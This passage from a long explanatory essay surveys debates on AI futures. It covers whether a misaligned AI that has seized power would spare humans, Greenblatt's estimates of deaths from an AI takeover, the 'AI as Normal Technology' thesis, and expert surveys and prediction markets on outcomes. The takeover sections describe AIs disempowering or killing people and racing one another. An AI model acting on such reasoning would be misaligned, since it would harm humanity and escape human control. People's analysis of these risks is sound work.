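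The ruler could also be generous while giving up only a small share of the wealth. Suppose AI makes the world economy 1,000 times larger and the ruler spends 99% of it on monuments and private spaceships. If the population stays the same, the remaining 1% would still give people ten times today's average income.

Some people take this argument further and expect secure power to improve a ruler's character. Past tyrants feared overthrow, needed their subjects' labour and heard mostly flattery. Under Mao, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, which made a famine worse. An honest AI adviser could have corrected their figures. A ruler with truthful advice and no rivals to fear might gradually become kinder, out of curiosity or because it is more pleasant to be a hero than a villain.

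Greed, fear and ignorance probably explain a large share of historical cruelty, but a secure ruler might simply stay comfortable and never ask whether anything should change. Nobody could make the ruler listen to an adviser, or stop the ruler from choosing one that always agreed. Wealth removes the practical reasons for cruelty, but some people also take pleasure in it. MacAskill is more worried about this, because he thinks likely dictators are more prone than average to sadism and psychopathy, and so more likely to do something like torture enemies for entertainment.

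If the ruler is kind, people keep their lives, their families and perhaps extraordinary wealth, but they lose the power to remove the ruler and probably much of the open argument that helps people notice moral mistakes. Barak thinks a future controlled by AI or by a small unelected group is not good, "even if we are materially well off", but people who put comfort before self-government could accept it. Whether it counts as a catastrophe also depends on whether it is permanent. MacAskill allows that a dictator could give up power after reflection, so that even a world dictatorship would leave several futures open.

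### Would a misaligned AI leave anyone alive?

If the ruler is a misaligned AI, people may not survive. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would have no reason to choose between the energy in living things and the energy in the Sun, because it could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The AI would also be safer without people, because they might build a second superintelligence.

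Christiano objected in the comments that this argument leaves out how little the AI would gain. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. Killing humanity would increase the total resources it could eventually reach in space by between a billionth and a trillionth. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against people would decide whether the AI spared them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in.

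An AI could prefer to keep humans alive because its training left it with some slight concern for them. It might expect a reward, for example from aliens it met later who cared about humans. Some theorists also propose trades with beings the AI could never contact, in which each side treats well those the other cares about because it expects the other to reason the same way. Or the AI might suspect that it was in a simulation built to test how it treated its makers.

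Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of care would be enough to save people, but he doesn't think it would be easier to produce than a large amount. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares the task to writing a computer system that usually runs an old, simple operating system but occasionally runs Windows 11. The programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11.

He and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a small wish to preserve people. Many humans who love nature would still like to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to change them. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including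 the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the morals of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these examples to illustrate how few such preferences would turn out well for humans, not as predictions.

The two sides also mean different things by caring "slightly". Someone who likes peaches 100 times as much as apples may buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one but prefer an extra galaxy to either. Sparing people would take a tiny share of the resources it can reach, but even a billionth of them could be a whole galaxy.

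Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of care, the kind that would stop most humans from wiping out an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, however much they could do with the galaxy. People may survive if AIs learn this restraint from human examples. AIs that care only about how much of something the universe ends up containing will have no reason to spare one planet.

### How many people would die?

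Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts rough numbers on these considerations. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He estimates an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that people would survive the AIs' industrial growth for this reason (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

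A slight motive could fail for several reasons. The AIs might be impatient, so that a month's delay seemed very costly to them. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. Or an AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations often fail to act on very minor priorities. Greenblatt then makes small adjustments, for example because some AIs might care a lot. He considers three causes of death:

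| Cause | Chance of human extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that ruins the environment or uses up the Earth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

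Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone alive.

The takeover is dangerous because an AI's slight motive to spare people wouldn't count for much in a fight. A weak AI might kill many people to make sure of winning, while a very strong one could leave them alone and still win. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because a side that delays by a few days could lose a large share of everything. If he is right, many competing AIs may be worse for human survival than a takeover by one, contrary to the hope that rivals would protect people by keeping one another in check.

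Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the percentages are guesses that depend on his definitions. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone very different without their informed consent, but not if they agree to become uploads. One reader of his notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, and doubted that aliens would want to spend resources on humans in particular when they could create a trillion happy beings of another kind.

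### Living on a spare planet

Soares is less certain that AI would kill everyone than the title of his book with Yudkowsky suggests. In his 2023 discussion with Christiano, he said that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or perhaps even around a star of its own, but that he didn't think it mattered much compared with losing the rest of the universe. In the supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky call it a cosmic-scale tragedy for humanity to end up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars.

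Another participant in the 2023 discussion objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If the real complaint is about the galaxies, the participant argued, telling people that they will almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting something for the wrong reason, as when climate activists claim that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares answered that he did expect people to die, and doubted that on reflection most would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

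People spared by an AI could still live well, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* considers such a comfortable world acceptable and more or less the default outcome, even if humans receive less than 1% of its income. The commenter thinks a world where AIs keep people poor and oppressed would be much worse but less likely.

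Greenblatt takes a darker view of the comfortable world, at least if misaligned AIs have seized power to bring it about, because he expects them to put the rest of the universe to much worse use than humans would. This is a judgement about the civilisation that the AIs would probably go on to create. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think such a civilisation worse than one that humans control. He adds that anyone willing to make that judgement has no strong reason to avoid making similar ones about countries, such as whether the long-run future would be better under American or Chinese dominance.

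## Why do some researchers expect society to muddle through?

Some researchers expect society to muddle through because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, even when a technology improves quickly. On this view, AI will bring large benefits and harms over several decades, and companies, courts and governments will adapt to it much as they adapted to electricity. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

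Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They wanted an alternative to the idea of AI as a new species that will decide its own future.

### From invention to ordinary use

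Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The last two make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. This table is adapted from one in Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
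| Building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Products take longer to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for real roads before it could gather the data for the next one.

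Good test results can also hide serious faults. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection.

Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained.

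AI products reach users much faster than electric motors did, but people can have access to a product and hardly use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both figures imply that AI made an hour of assisted work about 25% more productive, so the overall gain was small mainly because people used AI so little. The *guide* adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release.

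### What has to be true about AI, and what about people

The economic part of the argument depends mostly on premises about how AI spreads. Habits and organisations change slowly. Much of what a company knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each company. Regulators restrict the riskiest uses. These premises can all hold even if AI progress doesn't slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and they insist in the *guide* that neither a weak release nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis.

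Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will stay in control also depends on assumptions about what AI will be able to do. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, because humans can use AI to extend their own abilities. Computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks do. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test, because an experiment that seriously harmed its subjects would be unethical. They discount experiments in which an AI talks people into giving money to charity, since people often do that anyway.

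Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers now monitor machines. They think market forces will encourage this, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and later shut down.

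This partly answers Critch's worry that competition will push companies to stop supervising their AI. Regulators have also ended races to cut corners on safety before, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking. But car crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies faced much weaker pressure, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more like the social media case, so Waymo's success gives little reason to expect markets to prevent it.

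### Preparing for shocks instead of preventing them

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep working. In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing regardless of what the AI was told. Resilience also includes protecting the free press, reporting AI accidents, shielding whistleblowers and giving governments more technical expertise.

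The alternative is nonproliferation, which restricts powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restrictions failed. They admit the choice depends on who is right about superintelligence. Releasing models openly would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course.

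Slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic argument but thought the dangers of AI might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling their products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agreeing that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers. This is plausible for software, where a company can use AI to find and fix its own weaknesses first. The argument is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a country can't vaccinate its population as quickly as a company can update its software.

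### A rapid scenario with moderate growth

Most economists also expect gradual change. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run that governments and private forecasters typically predict.

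On average, the economists surveyed gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does them at least as cheaply and reliably as people do today, and research that once took years takes months or days.

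Respondents also forecast what would happen if the rapid scenario came true:

- Experts expected annual growth of around 4%, and the economists 3.5%.
- The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.
- Economists expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050.

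These would be large changes, but each has a precedent in American history. An economy growing by 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, compared with four years in Christiano's *slow* takeoff. The economists' rapid scenario therefore involves much slower growth than the scenario AI safety researchers adopted as the gradual one.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and diffusion. The experts expected modest growth partly for reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, such as adoption lags and the slow spread of earlier technologies. They also cited an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

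But the rapid scenario would leave people far fewer tasks to move into than those earlier technologies did. The study cites economic models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth then becomes faster than exponential. It also cites two researchers who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Economists' forecasts varied much more in the rapid scenario than in their overall predictions, so 3.5% is the middle of a wide range.

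### What had happened by 2026

In early 2026, the American economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. Thompson noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Radiology is an older example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, even though they apparently haven't identified anything radiologists still do better than AI.

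Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread, according to one of the studies that Karger and colleagues review. Another study found similar declines in Denmark, but they weren't strongly linked to whether companies had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them. Growth would also be average and unemployment low shortly before a sudden change, if one is coming. The data count against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but they can't show what will happen when AI is much more capable.

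Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that capability. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well AI would do on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, that meant solving only five of 15 problems, so the score is imprecise. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

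People who expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast a score of 40% on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming benchmark (88%, against an actual 80.9%).

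Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. Lawyers' work, for example, is different from answering bar exam questions. Revenue is harder for them to dismiss, because customers pay for products they expect to use. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

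Even $30 billion is only about 0.1% of annual US output, so the claim that diffusion was at an early stage still holds. But if revenue kept growing 4.8-fold each year, it would exceed a tenth of current US output within three years. Either that growth will slow sharply, or AI will spread much faster than electricity did.

### AI that arranges its own adoption

Most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are tasks people have to do, such as learning a new tool, redesigning an office or writing down what experienced staff know. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of this itself by watching employees work, asking them questions, building its own software and training its users, so the company would barely have to adapt.

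Imagine that a hospital needs ten years to adopt a new system: seven to redesign its work and train its staff, and three for safety trials and official approval. If AI did the first part instantly, adoption would still take three years. That is 3.3 times as fast as before, but it isn't instant. In general, if AI reduces the time for a share *a* of a process to almost nothing and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

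1 / (1 − *a*)

Automating 70% of the process makes it 3.3 times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 20 times as fast. As the automated share *a* approaches 1, the limit on the speedup disappears. AI could therefore seem like a normal technology until it does the last few per cent of the work.

Governments can also shorten the time that diffusion still takes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slow clinical trials would delay an AI-designed medicine, but they want regulators to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. They still expect institutions to set the pace of change, but if their advice works, diffusion will be faster than the history of electricity suggests.

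Both sides of this debate agree on when the argument about diffusion stops working. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with people who had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Everyone who wrote it agrees that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. Once such an AI took over one task, it would also be better than people at whatever task they moved to next.

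Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion ultimately depends on a premise about capability, that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think an AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable, as self-driving cars did, and that this would limit the pace of progress. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of their essay, raises the possibility that an AI with superhuman programming skills would also have picked up general skills, and could then master other fields with little feedback. A reader of the joint statement similarly asked whether an AI might learn to book complicated trips from ten examples instead of 10,000.

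The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out AI research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. That result covers one generation of models, and the group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

AI has overcome other limits quickly. The joint statement said that AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI arrived. Six months later, Google reported that a few dozen of its agents had built a computer operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's account, partly because its "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, but concluded that agents could now work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. The statement also predicted that AI would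 still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But in 2026, AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

### For a decade, or for good?

The joint statement predicted that the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did at the time of writing, with people still doing most jobs, though the contributors from "AI 2027" only barely agreed. All the contributors supported many of the same policies, including independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and keeping AI away from control of critical systems. They all thought a secret surge in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and they could agree on all of this without agreeing about where AI would eventually lead.

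Narayanan and Kapoor look beyond 2029, but not indefinitely. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. In their original essay, they don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have foreseen computers.

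Fifty years of muddling through could still end in extinction or a superb future. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome but give no probabilities for it or for those extremes, because they think nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. Someone who gave extinction a 45% chance and muddling through 55% would have the same median outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly less worried than that. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero, and are more concerned about inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential, but they don't explain how societies would recover from them. A lasting surveillance state would be one of the permanent flawed futures that MacAskill and others fear.

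Since 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have given more attention to what could prove them wrong. The *guide* explained that they had said little about self-improving AI because better designs wouldn't remove obstacles in the outside world. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers that July, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He added that he wasn't very worried about this. By November, he and Kapoor were starting a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, with measuring progress towards self-improvement as one of its main aims.

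The *guide* describes their view and that of "AI 2027" as two different accounts of how technology changes society, which people can't easily average. They wrote that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

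## What do surveys and forecasts show about the shift?

Surveys show that AI safety researchers lost confidence in a single account of how catastrophe would happen, and that machine-learning researchers became less hopeful about an extremely good outcome. They show much less about whether anyone came to expect a lasting intermediate outcome. Nobody has published a study that tracks one group's estimates for all the possible outcomes, so the evidence comes from surveys of different people, forecasting websites, and a few individuals' written estimates.

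### Many routes to catastrophe

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these was to be the cause:

- "Superintelligence", the classic story in which one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world
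- many influence-seeking AIs that fail together, as in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- AIs that pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in the first part
- a war between humans that AI helps to bring about
- deliberate misuse of AI
- anything else

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "anything else". As a group, these researchers thought the classic story no more likely than the others, although it had received far more attention. Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random.

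The most direct evidence of a change of mind is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They were relying on memory, and their answers are hard to interpret because one scenario's share of the total falls whenever another's rises. Suppose a researcher once gave catastrophe a 20% chance, with "Superintelligence" accounting for three quarters of that, or 15%. If the researcher then starts to worry about war and misuse as well and raises the chance of catastrophe to 30%, the share for "Superintelligence" falls to half, although its own chance is still 15%.

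All of these scenarios end in existential catastrophe, so the answers only address how one might happen. The researchers' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was about 10%, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), which draws on a fuller, unpublished version of the results.

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. These figures don't show that anyone's estimate rose from 10%, because the respondents were different and the question was broader. Their priorities are better evidence of the shift. Some 73% wanted more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover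 by misaligned AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had recommended memos about human takeovers. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

### Less hope among the people who build AI

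Machine-learning researchers have several times estimated the probabilities of the whole range of AI outcomes. They assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The example in the question of an extremely good effect is rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example of an extremely bad one is human extinction.

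An early survey of this kind, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), found that experts put the combined chance of the two bad categories at about one in three. According to Alexander's summary, people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. A later survey with fewer philosophers could therefore look more optimistic even if nobody had changed their mind.

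*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%.

We can't tell from the medians where the missing ten points went. Each median is the middle answer for a single category, and the person who gave it may be far from the middle in another. The medians also don't have to add up to 100%. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which Grace and colleagues also report, the medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad, a total of 75%.

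The 2019 figures are still useful because they cover all five categories. The three middle categories add up to 53 points and the two extremes to 22. If the respondents were typical, machine-learning researchers' expectations were not strongly bimodal to begin with.

From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, also fell slightly, but the medians did not change. This suggests that high estimates became rarer or lower. Over the same period, researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047 but did not come to expect more extreme outcomes.

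The surveys sampled the same profession each time but did not track the same individuals. The 2022 round covered researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and the 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest. The response rate was only 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, though the team found no sign that this had distorted the results much.

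Grace's survey also had a 2024 round. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon. In March 2026, bettors in DismalScientist's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), which depends on the results, were still waiting for them.

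More recent surveys have asked about other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may well have grown more worried, but a person might want a slower pace for fear of extinction, unemployment or dictatorship, and the answers don't show which.

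Some surveys distinguish between dangers but don't cover good outcomes. In 2023, 73% of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. The share was 47% for automation leaving most people economically powerless, which is close to the process that Kulveit and colleagues later described. These answers can't be converted into probabilities, because concern reflects both how likely a danger is and how bad it would be.

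*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. In late 2025, its 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts gave five of these risks a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The five include the centralisation of power, as well as inequality and unemployment. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The world could recover from either, so the study shows how seriously experts take these dangers in the near term, but not what outcome they expect in the long run.

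### Five worlds

In April 2023, *Five Worlds of AI*, by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, named five possible futures, which forecasters have since used as a standard list. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, and Barak has warned of an AI-assisted "hot mess". The list first divides the futures by how much AI changes.

- **AI-Fizzle:** progress soon runs out of steam. AI still matters, but it disappoints people in the way that nuclear power did.
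- **Futurama:** AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one. People still use it as a tool, and it does much more good than harm.
- **AI-Dystopia:** the technology is similar to Futurama's, but it mainly serves surveillance and a tiny elite, and rulers no longer need people who might refuse their orders.
- **Singularia:** AI improves itself until it resembles an alien civilisation, and treats people as a benevolent god might.
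- **Paperclipalypse:** AI becomes just as powerful, but is hostile or indifferent to people, and they die out.

Singularia and Paperclipalypse are the two outcomes in the classic argument, and the other three worlds fall between them. Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. They described the worlds as extreme cases and said the real future might mix them or move from one to another. They added that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, just as people today disagree about whether modern capitalism has been a success. One reader complained that the list left out futures that change everything in both good and bad ways, like Hanson's age of ems.

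Forecasters on Metaculus can assign a probability to each of the five worlds in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has two markets on the same worlds, *Which AI future will we get?* and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* The table gives the probabilities at three dates, in per cent.

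| World | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, first market, May 2025 | Manifold, second market, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8 | 6 | 10 |
| Futurama | 27.1 | 36 | 36 |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Singularia | 20 | 19 | 38 |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5 | 30 | 7 |
| *Three middle worlds together* | *63.6* | *51* | *55* |
| *Two extreme worlds together* | *36.5* | *49* | *45* |

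The last two columns (30% in May and 7% in December) come from separate markets with different traders, so much of the gap could have existed all along rather than reflecting a fall in fear of extinction. Both markets are also small, with 69 traders in the first and 77 in the second. A single bet of 2,000 made up about a fifth of all trading on the second.

A bet of that size can change the probability in a small market substantially. In a simple market of this kind, people trade with a program that holds *Y* shares that pay out on yes and *N* shares that pay out on no. The program keeps *Y* × *N* constant and sets the probability of yes at *N*/(*Y* + *N*). If it holds 1,500 of each, the probability is 50%, and one bet of 2,000 on yes raises it to 84%. If it holds 15,000 of each, the same bet raises the probability only to 56%.

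Other traders can correct such a jump if they expect to profit, but these markets don't pay out until 2150, so hardly anyone has a reason to. The creator of the first market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

The two Manifold markets differ by 23 percentage points on extinction but by only four on the two extremes combined. Both groups of traders gave intermediate scenarios slightly more than half the probability, and disagreed mainly about whether an extreme future would be good or bad. This is consistent with traders expecting superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly, but being very unsure whether it will arrive.

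Metaculus forecasts changed less. By October 2025, Futurama had risen to 29.9% and AI-Dystopia to 26.3%, while Singularia had fallen to 18.3%. This is a small move towards the middle, but it covers only three months, and the number of forecasters rose from 230 to 245, so the new forecasters may explain some of it.

The Metaculus question also closes at the end of 2049, so a forecaster could be sure that AI will eventually either save or destroy humanity and still choose Futurama as the world they expect at that date. One Manifold trader thought Futurama was overrated because it would last only if everyone stopped trying to build superintelligence. The same trader thought AI-Dystopia was the most stable world with mid-level AI, because a dictatorship could have an AI rule over it forever.

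### Eleven worriers and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the fullest breakdown of outcomes from people on both sides of the argument. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to read, argue and make forecasts for eight weeks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups hardly persuaded each other. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

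At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked everyone to assign probabilities to 11 possible outcomes by 2100. The table combines some of these outcomes by adding their medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. "Well-being" is how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10, and "powerful AI" is AI that surpasses people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

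| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, deliberately or not, or people use it to do so | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| AI or its users cut the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| AI in wide use, well-being below 4 | 3% | 6.5% |
| AI in wide use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
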